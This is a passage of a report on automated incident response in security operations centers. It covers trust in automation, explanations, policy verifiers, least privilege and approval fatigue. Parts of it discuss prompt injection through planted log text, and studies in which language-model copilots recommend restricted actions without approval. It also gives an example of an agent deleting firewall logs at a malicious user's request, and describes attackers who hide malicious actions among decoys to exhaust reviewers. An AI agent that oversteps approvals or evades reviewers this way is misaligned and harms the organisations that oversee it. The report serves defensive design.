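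Randomising is also less effective when there are few options. The guard can be in only two places, whereas a good cipher has too many possible keys for anyone to guess. Randomising lowers the average loss from 5 to 3.33, but it raises the largest possible loss from 5 to 10. *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies* (Conitzer, 2017) describes such strategies as a generalisation of maximin strategies, which secure the best guaranteed average result. That guarantee does not rule out a ruinous loss on a single night, so a company that could not survive losing the first server should guard it every night and accept the higher average loss.

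Containment is often just a choice between isolating a machine now and waiting. If the evidence that a laptop is compromised is well above the threshold for acting, randomly leaving it connected one time in three would only help the attacker. A SOC should therefore randomise where it looks but follow fixed rules for how it responds to what it finds.

Those fixed rules cannot stay secret for long. The help desk has to know why the software disables accounts and how to restore them, and managers have to know which systems it will never disconnect. Anyone who takes over an employee's mailbox may find these rules too. An attacker gains little from learning a limit on the number of actions, but can use an exemption to decide where to attack. If the software never isolates the payroll server on payday, an attacker who knows this will attack it then. Random checks on other days won't help, so the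 company needs to monitor that server more closely on payday and have someone on call who can disconnect it.

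## How do unpredictable actions change the trust of the people in charge?

The people in charge of an automated response system include the analysts who approve or undo its actions and the managers who decide what it may do without approval. If they cannot predict what it will do, they may stop using it even though it is usually right. They may also stop checking it after it has run smoothly for months, and then miss a failure. Researchers have studied both reactions for decades, mostly in simulated factories, cockpits and clinics, and much less often in security operations centers.

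### Trust, reliance and calibrated trust

Trust is an attitude, while reliance is a behavior. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) gives the definition that most later researchers use, in which trust is a person's belief-based attitude that someone else or a machine will help them reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and they have something to lose. An analyst relies on a copilot by accepting its recommendation, and may do so without trusting it because forty other alerts are waiting. An analyst may also trust the copilot but have no time to open it.

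In *Humans and Automation*, Parasuraman and Riley (1997) use "misuse" for relying too much on automation and "disuse" for relying too little on it. Lee and See give examples of both. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty failed to step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automated controllers and lost their benefits. In the payroll case, it would be misuse if an analyst approved the isolation of a healthy server without opening the logs, and disuse if the analyst ignored the copilot's correct warning about the administrator's account.

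Parasuraman and Riley say that false alarms commonly cause disuse, often because whoever set the alarm did not consider how rare the real danger was. Distrust of such an alarm can be accurate, as in the earlier example, where only one automatic action in six was right. Ignoring the alerts altogether would still be a mistake, since a one in six chance of a real attack is well worth checking.

Trust is calibrated when it matches what the system can do, which is separate from the calibration of a model's own confidence. Lee and See add that trust should also be specific to each function. If an agent is right on 95% of its proposals for laptops and 60% of those for servers, and four fifths of its proposals concern laptops, it is right 88% of the time overall. An analyst who expects 88% accuracy on both is well calibrated on average but trusts the agent far too much on servers, where mistakes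 do the most damage. Trust should also change over time. If a model update lowers the agent's accuracy on laptops to 80%, an analyst who still expects 95% will approve too many proposals.

### Does trust begin with predictability?

In the 1980s and 1990s, the engineering psychologist Bonnie Muir proposed that trust in machines grows in stages, as psychologists had suggested it does between people. Jieun Lee (2020), in *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control*, sets out the three stages:

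| Basis of trust | What the person expects | Example in a SOC |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Predictability | The machine acts consistently in a given situation | The agent has isolated the machine named in the alert every time |
| Dependability | The machine as a whole is capable | Analysts let the agent handle laptop alerts without watching each step |
| Faith | The machine will cope with situations nobody has seen it face | Managers expect the agent to handle a new type of attack |

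Muir used "predictability" in roughly the SOC manager's sense.

Muir and Moray tested the theory in 1996 with a simulated milk pasteurisation plant, where operators could leave a pump on automatic control or run it by hand. Operators tended to use the automation when they trusted it and to work by hand when they did not. But the stages of trust appeared in the opposite order to the one the theory predicted. Faith was the best predictor of overall trust at first, then dependability, and finally predictability.

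Jieun Lee rebuilt the plant and repeated the experiment with 12 male students. This time, dependability was generally the best predictor throughout. It was also the best predictor in a driving simulator. Three decades of everyday experience with automation may have changed what people expect of it, or the small samples may have produced different results by chance.

Lee and See's simpler explanation for the reversed order is that people base their trust on whatever information they have. Muir and Moray's operators had read about the automation's purpose before they saw it work, so they could begin only with faith. A manager who buys an agent after a demonstration is in much the same position. Muir's sequence is therefore a poor guide to when each kind of trust appears. Her categories are still useful, because a SOC that has only a vendor's description of an agent has no evidence yet of how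 consistently the agent behaves.

### Which errors do the most damage?

A small fault with unpredictable results can reduce trust more than a large, constant one. Lee and See report this finding from Muir and Moray's experiments and a later study. Operators can learn to compensate for a constant fault, and people will even rely on faulty automation if they know about the fault beforehand. A security operations center can send the cases an agent always gets wrong to an analyst, but it cannot do this with random mistakes.

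Jieun Lee's results weaken this finding somewhat. In the new pasteurisation experiments, the type of fault had little effect on trust, and people seemed to care more about whether a failure created a serious risk. The study had so few participants that it could easily have missed a moderate effect. Still, managers may not forgive an agent for taking the payroll server offline on payday, even if they could have foreseen it.

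Average reliability is also a poor guide to trust. Lee and See found that people tend to judge a system by its worst behaviour, and that early failures have a lasting effect. Trust holds up better when reliability starts high and falls than when it starts low and improves. Dzindolet and colleagues, whose work Lee and See summarise, found that people who expect automation to be perfect may reject it once they see it make mistakes. Several researchers have estimated the reliability below which trust collapses, with results ranging from 60% to 90%. No single threshold applies to a SOC, but an automated response that is right one time in six would fall far below all of these estimates.

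Once people have switched automation off, it is hard for them to regain trust in it. They can watch a tool that only supplies information without acting on what it shows, but they have to turn on a pump controller to see how well it works. Lee and See suggest that this may be why trust doesn't fully recover after a machine becomes more reliable. A SOC can avoid the problem by having an agent record the action it would have taken while a person makes the decision. In an interview with Underhill (2026) in *Agentic Security*, Tim Leehealey, founder of the AI security vendor Strike48, recommends this approach and says he would grade the agent against the team before letting it act.

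False alarms and missed attacks probably affect trust differently. Researchers use "compliance" for acting on a system's warnings and "reliance", in a narrower sense, for taking no action while the system indicates that all is well. False alarms give people a reason to comply less. In one experiment that Lee and See describe, people responded to warnings more slowly when some were false, but a rumour that understated how often false alarms occurred counteracted the effect. Missed attacks give people a reason to stop relying on the system's silence, but only if they find out about them. In a SOC, analysts see most false alarms but may never hear of an attack that the system dismissed. As a result, they may come to trust its warnings too little while still trusting its silence too much.

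An attacker can make both problems worse. *Calibrated Trust in AI for Security Operations* (2025), a theoretical paper, describes attackers who flood a SOC with false alarms until the analysts ignore them, or who arrange their activity so that the system's explanation looks harmless. The pasteurisation plant experiments had no attacker trying to deceive the operators, so they cannot show how trust holds up against one. The paper recommends handling a loss of trust like any other incident: find the cause, restrict what the software may do, tell the analysts what happened, and test the fix before lifting the restrictions. Telling analysts promptly matters because they may otherwise mistake their own software's actions for an attacker's, as happened in the 2025 incident that Enriquez described.

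### How trust affects individual decisions

In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) measured how people's trust changed as they worked with a simulated AI assistant. Members of the public answered science questions, and doctors diagnosed patients from lists of symptoms. Each experimental group had 30 members of the public or 20 doctors, and each person handled 30 cases. For each case, they answered alone, saw the assistant's answer and confidence, and could then change their answer. After learning the correct answer, they rated their trust in the assistant from 0 to 10. The doctors' assistant was right about 71% of the time.

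Even though the doctors were working in their own field, their latest trust rating was closely related to whether they then accepted the assistant's diagnosis. When their first diagnosis differed from the assistant's, they accepted 26% of its wrong diagnoses (misuse) if their trust was high, compared with 8% if it was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses (disuse) if their trust was low, compared with 40% otherwise.

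These figures do not prove that trust caused the difference, because the researchers did not assign trust levels at random. A naturally confident doctor may both distrust the assistant and reject its advice. The researchers also pooled all the decisions, so a few persistently distrustful doctors could account for many of the low-trust cases.

The experiments that changed the assistant's behaviour are stronger evidence, because the researchers assigned people to groups at random or in turn and compared the results. When trust fell below 5, the assistant gave reasons for its answer. When trust rose above 8, it gave reasons why the answer might be wrong. In the last experiment, members of the public answered science questions with a real language model, the small Llama 3.1 8B. The results cover cases in which the person and the model first disagreed:

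| Outcome | Ordinary assistant | Assistant that adapted to trust |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct advice rejected when trust was low | 65.1% | 44.4% |
| Wrong advice accepted when trust was high | 56.4% | 42.4% |
| Final answers correct when trust was low or high | 58.4% | 67.8% |

When people's trust was high, even making them wait ten seconds before deciding led them to accept fewer wrong answers. But when trust was low, showing a message that the AI was thinking, when it was doing no extra work, did not make people more willing to accept good advice. A wait this short would add little to the time needed to approve isolating a server, though nobody tested it on security staff.

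A SOC would struggle to copy the whole method. The assistant's measure of trust came from ratings that participants typed in after every case. When Srinivasan and Thomason tried to estimate trust from the record of questions and answers alone, their best method's estimates had a correlation of only about 0.51 with those ratings. Participants also learned the correct answer immediately, whereas an analyst may wait weeks to learn whether an alert was real, or never find out, and so has much less evidence for judging how far to trust the assistant.

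Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, argue that researchers apply the idea of calibrated trust too widely. It assumes that someone can establish the right answer, that the standard for judging it stays the same and that the options are known. These conditions hold fairly well for deciding whether a laptop is compromised, but not for deciding whether to take the payroll server offline, because that depends on how the company weighs late salaries against stolen records and on whether anyone has thought of a third option. An analyst can have perfectly calibrated trust in an agent's ability to detect intruders and still have no good reason to let it make the second decision.

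### Do explanations help?

If people distrust a system because they can't foresee its actions, explaining those actions seems an obvious remedy. *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (Rajhans, 2025) tested this with 12 security analysts and 12 graduate students with a background in IT security. They used AI recommendations to help them sort simulated alerts into real threats, harmless anomalies and false positives. Every participant used all four types of explanation, with four alerts for each type. One type, the counterfactual explanation, described what would have changed the recommendation, such as the sender's address not being on a list of known threats.

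| Explanation | Correct decisions | Time per alert | Workload (0–100) | Trust score (0–100) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Confidence display | 65% | 18.4 seconds | 37.5 | 54.2 |
| Short written reasons | 71% | 16.7 seconds | 42.1 | 62.7 |
| Counterfactual | 78% | 21.2 seconds | 58.3 | 71.4 |
| Confidence display with optional reasons | 82% | 19.1 seconds | 49.6 | 77.9 |

The combined display did best, though its lead in accuracy over the counterfactual was small enough to be due to chance. Participants made about 79 correct decisions out of 96 with it, compared with 68 with written reasons alone. Participants read the written reasons quickly and sometimes accepted them uncritically, and novices were especially likely to trust them too much.

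The study is useful mainly for comparing explanation designs. It had no group without explanations, so it can't show whether any design was better than none. Rajhans calls the trust score "trust calibration", but it comes from a questionnaire about how much people trusted the system, so a higher score could mean either better judgement or more overtrust. The results also don't separate cases where the AI was right from cases where it was wrong. Rajhans works at Palo Alto Networks, which sells AI security products, and describes the design advice as preliminary because the sample was small.

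Evidence from other fields suggests that explanations can make wrong advice more persuasive. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026), which argues against relying on explanations to build trust, cites research in which explanations from language models made people more likely to rely on both correct and incorrect answers. It also cites a study in which people trusted placebo explanations, which contained no useful information, about as much as genuine ones. If analysts respond the same way, putting a paragraph of reasons beside an "isolate" button could raise the approval rate without improving their judgement.

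Afroogh and colleagues also describe a study of 457 clinicians diagnosing acute respiratory failure. Advice from a biased AI system, accompanied by explanations, lowered their accuracy by 9.1 percentage points. The explanations did not help the clinicians recognise the bias, so they were not an adequate safeguard. The drop in accuracy does not show that the explanations made matters worse, because it combines their effect with that of the bad advice.

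Srinivasan and Thomason's results help reconcile these findings. When trust was low, people rejected good advice less often if they saw reasons supporting the AI's answer, but showing those reasons in every case made the doctors less accurate overall. Reasons against the answer helped when trust was high. Explanations therefore seem to help when they make people reconsider a decision they were about to make out of habit, and to do harm when they only reassure them.

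An explanation is probably most useful to a SOC when an analyst can check it. For example, "The administrator's account logged in from a finance workstation, and the maintenance schedule lists no work there" gives the analyst two facts to look up, whereas "This login is unusual for an administrator" sounds reasonable but gives them little to verify.

### What security leaders say, and what they do

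Security leaders often say they want AI agents but do not trust them enough yet. Strike48 surveyed security leaders for a 2026 report, which Underhill summarised in July without giving the number of respondents.

| Answer in Strike48's survey | Share |
| --- | --- |
| AI agents should do basic SOC work | 84% |
| Have deployed agents for at least one purpose | 36% |
| Are ready to automate basic SOC tasks | 22% |
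| Worry about unintended or harmful actions | 71% |
| Worry about invented conclusions | 69% |
| Worry about decisions based on incomplete data | 57% |
| Name lack of trust in AI outputs as the main reason for not deploying agents widely | 52% |

Strike48 sells AI agents for security work, so presenting trust as a problem that good engineering can solve helps its sales. The gap between 84% and 36% also does not measure distrust, because 84% of respondents in the same survey said their security tools could not access all their log data, which would be a good reason to delay even for someone who trusted the agents completely.

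Leehealey told Underhill that one confident wrong answer can make an analyst stop believing any of the agent's answers, and defined a trustworthy agent as a predictable one. This is consistent with the research on worst behaviour and unpredictable faults, but it is a vendor's opinion rather than a measurement.

Other vendor figures show that people use systems they have doubts about. The headline of Kelly's November article on the Dropzone AI survey said that trust was still lacking, yet many respondents already used AI for autonomous investigations. The same survey found that SOCs never investigate or validate 55% of alerts, and that only 2% of organisations fully investigate every one. For many alerts, the alternative to an imperfect AI investigation is therefore no investigation. A manager might reasonably use an agent for those alerts but not let it disable accounts.

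People's stated attitudes to automation can also differ from how they use it. Lee and See summarise work by Dzindolet and colleagues in which participants said they preferred automated aids to human ones but were more likely to disregard the automated aids. A survey of attitudes cannot measure how often analysts overrule an agent, undo its actions or switch it off.

An analyst's rejection rate does not by itself show whether their trust in the AI is calibrated. Suppose two analysts each review 100 proposals, of which 20 are wrong, and each rejects 20. The first rejects exactly the wrong ones. The second rejects 20 at random, catching only about 4 of the mistakes and blocking about 16 good actions. Only the first analyst's trust is calibrated, but the SOC can't tell the two apart without finding out afterwards which proposals were right.

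None of the surveys and experiments above tracked whether staff in a working SOC switched a feature off after it took a wrong automatic action, how long they left it off, or what persuaded them to turn it back on. A study that did so would provide the most direct evidence of how unpredictable actions affect trust. For now, the claim that erratic agents lead SOCs to abandon automation is a reasonable inference from other kinds of work and from survey answers.

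### Can a consistent system make people careless?

The main objection to making a system predictable is that people stop watching it. Muir and Moray found that the more operators trusted the automation, the less they monitored it. Lee and See describe experiments in which people with several tasks overlooked failures in highly reliable automation, while people who only had to watch it noticed almost all of them. Researchers got the same results when they repeated the experiments with experienced pilots and with rarer faults. SOC analysts nearly always have several tasks, so experience alone is unlikely to keep them from missing failures.

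Watching less is sometimes reasonable. Suppose an agent proposes 100 laptop isolations, one of them wrong, and an analyst needs ten minutes to check each one properly. Checking them all takes nearly 17 hours and costs about $1,000 at $60 an hour, to prevent one mistake that costs $500. If the proposals concerned a payment server, where a wrong isolation costs $200,000, the same checks would be well worth the money. Lee and See mention a similar argument, that imperfect monitoring may reflect a balance between the effort of monitoring and the chance of a failure.

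This calculation works only while the error rate stays at one in a hundred. If a model update or a new attack raises it to ten in a hundred, an analyst who has stopped checking won't notice. Carelessness is hard to predict from personality. In one study, people who scored high on a questionnaire about complacency detected 53.4% of the failures of a consistently reliable system, while low scorers detected 18.7%. Choosing analysts who describe themselves as suspicious of automation might not help.

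Practice may be more effective. In a flight simulation that Lee and See describe, participants watched an automated engine display while doing other tasks. Those who took over the monitoring for ten minutes were substantially better at detecting later failures. A SOC could have analysts investigate some alerts from scratch, without seeing the agent's verdict, so that they keep their skills and can compare their own conclusions with the agent's.

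Predictability supports well-founded trust only if people can also see when the system fails. An employee whose laptop stops working will call the help desk, but nobody will call about an attack the agent dismissed. Randomly checking dismissed alerts helps little because attacks are rare. If the agent dismisses 5 of the 20 real alerts in the earlier example of 10,000 alerts a day, an analyst who rechecks 100 dismissed alerts has only about a 5% chance of finding a missed attack. Simulated attacks reveal far more, since an agent that misses a quarter of attacks has a 99.7% chance of missing at least one in 20 independent tests.

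Analysts can detect an agent's weaknesses more easily when it fails consistently. A single test will expose an agent that always misses a particular attack, but one that misses the attack half the time at random has an even chance of passing, and analysts may then trust it more.

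## How can automatic actions be kept within fixed rules?

A company can enforce its response policy more dependably by having ordinary software decide which of an agent's proposed actions may run than by writing the policy into the agent's instructions. A language model may follow an instruction in one run and not in the next, and text that an attacker planted in a log can override the instruction. The software, called a policy verifier, applies written rules and always gives the same answer for the same proposal and facts. For example, the rules may require recorded permission to isolate the payroll server. If an agent proposes isolating it and no permission is on record, the verifier blocks the action. The verifier doesn't use the agent's reasons, so a false explanation in the logs can't change its decision.

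A verifier enforces policy but doesn't ensure that the agent makes the right decision, so the agent could still isolate a colleague's workstation instead of the clerk's.

### How a verifier repairs a plan

*SOCpilot* (Barbieri, Vaz de Meneses and colleagues, 2026) describes a verifier built for a copilot that chooses from five actions: collecting forensic evidence, isolating a host (a computer on the network), resetting administrator passwords, blocking an outside address and restoring a host. Four rules apply to these actions.

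| Rule | What the verifier does if a plan breaks it |
| --- | --- |
| Isolate a host that shows signs of a reverse shell, a connection through which an attacker types commands | Adds the isolation |
| Collect evidence before restoring a host | Adds evidence collection before the restoration |
| Restore a host only with approval | Removes the restoration |
| Isolate a host only with approval | Removes the isolation |

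Suppose the copilot's plan has only one step, restoring a host. The verifier checks the plan in three passes. The first looks for missing mandatory steps and adds none, because there is no sign of a reverse shell. The second adds evidence collection, because restoring the host can destroy traces of the attack. The third removes the restoration because it finds no approval for it. The analyst receives a plan that only collects evidence, with a record of both changes and the rules behind them. Running the verifier on this plan again changes nothing.

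The order of the passes matters because, read literally, the rules let the verifier add an isolation action in the first pass and then remove it in the third if nobody has approved it. The verifier also has a less strict setting, which keeps unapproved actions in the plan and marks them as waiting for a person's decision.

Barbieri and colleagues considered using a second language model as the judge, but its verdicts could vary too. Other tools, such as AgentSpec and Progent, check each tool call a live agent makes against fixed rules before the call runs.

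### Putting the rules in the prompt

The researchers measured how often copilots break such rules, using 200 real incidents from one SOC in the financial sector. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.2 each wrote two plans per incident, one with the rules in the prompt and one without, for 800 plans in total. Both versions of the prompt listed the five actions and marked those that needed approval.

| Model | Plans with a violation, no rules in prompt | Plans with a violation, rules in prompt | Unapproved restorations, no rules | Unapproved restorations, rules in prompt |
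| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 36% | 87% | 65 | 173 |
| GPT-5.2 | 54% | 47% | 104 | 89 |

Adding the rules to the prompt made Claude break them more than twice as often, almost entirely because it recommended more restorations. Two of the four rules mention restoring a host, which may have made restoration look like an expected step, but the study did not test the cause. GPT-5.2 broke the rules slightly less often. Newer models may react differently. A SOC that puts its policy in the prompt therefore needs to measure whether this reduces or increases violations by its own model.

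The verifier removed 466 unapproved actions from the 800 plans, 431 of them restorations and 35 isolations. When the researchers repeated the whole experiment three times, the violation rate across incidents and both models stayed between 87.0% and 87.5%. A system can therefore be very stable and still break the rules most of the time. These are overall rates, so individual plans may have changed between runs.

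### What the verifier's success proves

None of these violations remained after the verifier edited the plans, but that is true by definition because the verifier deletes every unapproved action. A more informative test is whether it deleted anything useful. Barbieri and colleagues report that no plan lost a step that the SOC's analysts had taken in the same incident. But the analysts' records contained no restorations, so deleting 431 restorations could not have removed a matching step.

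The researchers counted no violations by the analysts in 200 incidents, in sharp contrast with the models, but they did not have the SOC's approval logs. They inferred approvals from the kind of task each analyst had recorded, so an isolation by an analyst counted as approved.

The study's counts suggest that the models benefited from the same inferred approvals. Analysts isolated a host in 191 of the 200 incidents. The models recommended isolation in about 756 of their 800 plans, and the verifier removed only 35 of these recommendations. That is close to the 36 we would expect if it removed them only in the nine incidents where analysts had isolated nothing, with four plans per incident. A "violation" in this study therefore seems to mean recommending a restricted action that the analysts didn't take, which would make it almost certain that the analysts themselves scored zero.

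The models also may not have done anything wrong, since a copilot's job is to recommend actions for a person to approve, and the list of five actions did not include asking for approval. The gentler setting fits this job better because it would have turned all 466 removals into requests, but analysts would have more to reject. When Claude had the rules in its prompt, 67% of its recommended steps matched what the analysts had done, compared with 93% after the verifier removed the unapproved ones.

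The main test triggered only the two approval rules. No incident showed signs of a reverse shell, and no plan restored a host without collecting evidence first, so the worked example above never occurred. A separate check with 18 candidate rules showed that the verifier can insert and reorder steps, but it did not measure how often models' plans would need such changes.

A verifier also can't add a step that no rule requires. Analysts reset administrator passwords in 191 incidents, but the models left this step out of 515 of the 764 plans for those incidents. The policy didn't require the reset, so none of these omissions violated it. In the payroll case, a plan without the reset would comply with the policy but leave the stolen administrator password working.

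The comparison between prompts is more reliable because the researchers scored both versions in the same way. The verifier's design is also easy to examine because they released the anonymised incidents, rules and software.

### Limits on what the agent can do

A verifier can't enforce rules if the agent can act without it. An agent with an administrator's password could send a command straight to the firewall, so only the software that runs approved actions should hold that password. Under the principle of least privilege, each account has only the permissions its job requires. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, written with agencies in four other countries, gives the example of an agent that installs software updates and can change any file. A malicious employee asks it to install an update and clean up the firewall logs, and it does both. Without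 permission to delete logs, the agent could not have carried out the second request.

The guidance also recommends using temporary credentials that expire when the job ends and checking permissions again before each action. If software checks permissions only when the agent starts, an attacker who takes over part of the system later can use a permission that should no longer apply.

A company can go further and stop the model from writing commands at all. In *Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy*, the model picks one of six kinds of action, such as blocking an address or disabling a user, and names a target. Ordinary software checks that the target has the right format and inserts it into a prewritten command.

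In the live test, the model proposed 41 actions, and the system held all of them for approval, so none ran. Thirty-six would have correctly blocked the address of someone guessing passwords. One was meant to stop a program, but the model took the target from the wrong field, an error the format check would have caught. The other four responded to a misused account by proposing to block the attacker's address instead of disabling the account. The format check would not have caught these, because both the action and the address were valid. The fixed list of actions keeps such mistakes within known bounds, but an attacker with a working password could still log in from another address.

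A cap on actions per hour limits the damage from a mistake that repeats. In the earlier example, wrongly isolating 10,000 laptops at $500 each cost at least $5 million. With a cap of 20 isolations an hour, the same mistake costs $10,000 in the first hour, and staff have time to notice it. But if a worm has infected 200 laptops, the cap leaves 180 of them connected after the first hour, so the system should alert someone who can raise the cap when it is reached. An attacker could also use up the cap with decoy attacks on laptops before attacking a server. A separate cap for each type of machine would prevent this.

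Some actions can also expire automatically, as Microsoft's automatic device isolation does. If an employee's laptop is isolated by mistake and the isolation expires after four hours, the laptop reconnects to the network even if nobody reviews the case. But the same timer would reconnect a machine that an attacker still controls, so the software should prompt an analyst to extend or end the isolation before it expires.

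Rollback means returning a system to its earlier state, and some containment actions allow it much more easily than others.

| Action | Can the SOC undo it? | What it can't get back |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Isolate a laptop | Yes, usually within minutes | The employee's lost time |
| Disable an account | Yes, if another administrator can sign in | Work that failed in the meantime |
| Quarantine a file | Yes | Work that needed the file |
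| Delete a file | Only from a backup | Changes since the backup |
| Restore a host | No | Evidence that nobody copied first |

The constrained-action system allows both quarantining and deleting files. A cautious SOC could disallow deletion, since quarantine also stops a malicious file from running. The guidance also recommends being able to return the agent itself to an earlier version that behaved well, which matters after a model update.

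Some machines and accounts need protection from any automatic action. In one test, Defender disabled all 18 accounts on a network, so a rule that looks at one account at a time is not enough. The verifier would need to count the administrator accounts that would still work after the next action, and refuse to disable the last one. It could miss the last one if it checked each incident separately and five incidents each disabled one administrator. The list of protected machines also has to be up to date, because a payroll server installed last week and never added to the list will have no protection.

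Sometimes the verifier won't have the facts it needs, for example because the machine is missing from the inventory or the inventory is offline. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends that agents stop and refer uncertain cases to a person. During containment, however, stopping lets the attack continue, and an attacker who could crash the verifier would disable the automated response. One solution is a backup playbook that may still isolate ordinary laptops on its own short list. All other actions would wait for the person on call.

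### Widening the agent's powers

*A Unified Framework for Human-AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers* (Mohsin, Janicke and colleagues, 2025) suggests that a new malware detector should only monitor during an initial trial, and take an active role once it has proved accurate.

Evidence that an agent's proposals are right builds up quickly only for common actions. If an agent proposes 300 laptop isolations and every one is right, the SOC can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of such proposals are wrong. If it proposes isolating a server ten times a year, collecting the same evidence would take 30 years, so the SOC would have to rely on simulated attacks for servers. A trial in which the agent only proposes actions also can't show how attackers would respond to those actions or what else the actions would break.

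Mohsin and colleagues define five levels of autonomy, from fully manual work (level 0) to minimal human oversight (level 4). At level 2, for instance, software isolates ordinary computers when it detects malware but waits for an analyst before isolating critical servers. They also propose a formula for the right amount of autonomy, A, on a scale from 0 to 1:

A = 1 − (λ₁C + λ₂R)(1 − T)

C is the complexity of the task, R is its risk and T is trust in the system, each from 0 to 1, and λ₁ and λ₂ are the weights given to complexity and risk. Suppose both weights are 0.5, and isolating the payroll server has a complexity of 0.4 and the maximum risk of 1. If trust is 0.9, the autonomy A is 1 − 0.7 × 0.1, or 0.93, which falls in the range for level 4. With complete trust, the formula gives full autonomy however high the risk. This is a serious flaw, because trusting the agent doesn't reduce the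 harm a payday outage would cause. The levels are useful for describing autonomy, but the harm from acting and from waiting is a better basis for choosing between them.

Zeltser (2026), in *The Security Autonomy Matrix*, recommends granting authority for one kind of action at a time and recording each decision in a table. Each row includes the level of autonomy, the person who answers for it and the date when the permission ends. The payroll company's table might look like this:

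| Action | The agent's authority | Who answers for it | Permission ends |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Isolate an ordinary laptop | Acts alone, up to 20 an hour | SOC manager | In six months |
| Disable an employee's account | Acts alone at night, asks during the day | SOC manager | In three months |
| Isolate the payroll server | Always asks | Head of finance | In one month |

If a permission has an end date, someone has to review the evidence for it again before renewing it. The permission should end early if the model changes, because the evidence came from the old model.

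### Approval gates and approval fatigue

An approval gate is a rule that an action may run only with recorded permission from an authorised person. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a common arrangement in which software first blocks actions on a forbidden list, then allows those on a low-risk list, and sends the rest to a person. The software sorts actions by how easily someone can undo them and how much damage they could do. At the payroll company, it might forbid deleting logs, allow isolating a laptop, and send the decision about the server to a person.

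The Australian Signals Directorate says that designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval. Otherwise, an attacker who convinced the agent that a server was unimportant could get it to act on that server without approval. Each approval should also name the action, the target and a time limit, so that permission to isolate a workstation doesn't also cover a server.

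Some approval gates let the reviewer change a proposed action as well as accept or reject it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) gives the example of Amazon's Bedrock Agents, which can hand control back to a person to edit an action's details. If an agent proposed isolating a payroll server, an analyst could change the target to a clerk's workstation instead of rejecting the proposal and waiting for another.

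The main weakness of approval gates is that people stop reading the requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this approval fatigue. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports that users approve 97% of the coding agent's permission requests. Most of those requests are probably harmless, so a high approval rate alone does not prove carelessness.

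In a controlled test, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding task and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers were working in an artificial environment where they had little to lose, and security analysts might be more careful with a real network. But analysts also face many requests, so a SOC that sends every action to a person could see a similar decline.

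In the earlier example of 10,000 alerts a day, the system proposes 119 containment actions, of which 100 are wrong. Spending ten minutes checking each proposal would take almost 20 hours of work a day. If hurried analysts caught wrong actions at the same rate as Anthropic's testers, they would stop about 14 and approve the other 86.

Sending fewer requests could therefore make the system safer. Turan (2026) explored this in *Oversight Has a Capacity* with a simulated reviewer who is perfectly reliable for the first 25 requests. Reliability then falls by two percentage points per request until it reaches 20%. Turan applied the model to 125 proposed actions by a coding agent, many of them deliberately hard to judge. Of the dangerous actions, 57% got through when the reviewer saw every proposal, and 42% got through when the software sent only the riskiest 64%.

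Turan acknowledges that this result follows from the assumed rate of fatigue, so it shows that a limit could exist but not where it lies for real analysts. In the simulation, an attacker could also exploit fatigue. With a cautious policy that sent 88% of routine actions for review, an attacker who hid one malicious action among 50 harmless ones succeeded 40% of the time. With a policy that sent only 26%, the attacker needed about 100 harmless actions to have any chance of success. In a SOC, an attacker could use decoy alerts in the same way.

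People also approve things they can't understand. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging users' files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the request did not explain what the command would do to the files. A request to "run containment script 7 on 10.0.4.12" would be just as unhelpful. An analyst needs to know that the address belongs to the payroll server, that isolating it will stop today's salary payments, and what evidence there is of an attack.

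People may pay more attention to larger decisions. Users of Anthropic's coding agent rejected 39% of its plans, compared with 3% of its individual requests, though plans may also give people more to disagree with. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) tested the timing of checks with 48 people who supervised agents and corrected their mistakes. Of these participants, 81% preferred checks at chosen points during the task to a single check at the end, and tasks took 13.5% less time with the chosen points. A SOC could ask for approval once, after the investigation and before the first disruptive action, instead of at every step. Unlike the mistakes in the study, some containment mistakes cannot be undone.

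A manager can test whether an approval gate works. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends measuring how long reviewers take and how often they change or reject proposals. It also recommends planting wrong proposals, with the actions blocked so that an approval does no harm. If reviewers approve almost everything, the agent is effectively acting alone, even if the policy requires human approval. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests moving reviewers between tasks and assigning people with the expertise to judge the proposals, which may reduce the complacency that reliable automation encourages.

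Even a careful reviewer may be asleep when an urgent request arrives. In *Humans Can’t Keep Up With AI Agents And Shouldn’t Try* (Witts, 2026), Google Cloud's chief operating officer calls human approval "just too slow" for many defences against attacks by AI agents. A company can decide in advance what the software does if nobody answers. After two minutes, for example, it might isolate a laptop without approval, but call a second person about the payroll server.

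To reduce approval fatigue, Anthropic replaces most approval requests with a classifier, a model that sorts commands into safe and risky. It blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the test with 1,053 testers, and did equally well late in a session. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this result, since fewer interruptions make its product more useful. A classifier isn't a fixed rule, and this one let through about one in nine dangerous commands. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems. A SOC could use a classifier to reduce approval requests, but it should keep fixed rules for actions it never wants to happen.

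### The Five Eyes guidance and the SOCs that go further

In guidance published on 1 May 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate and cybersecurity agencies from the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand advise organisations to assume that AI agents may behave unexpectedly. They recommend putting "resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains" until security practices and tests mature. They say organisations should use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never give them broad access to critical systems. They also say a person should approve any action where a mistake would have serious consequences, such as resetting a system or deleting critical records.

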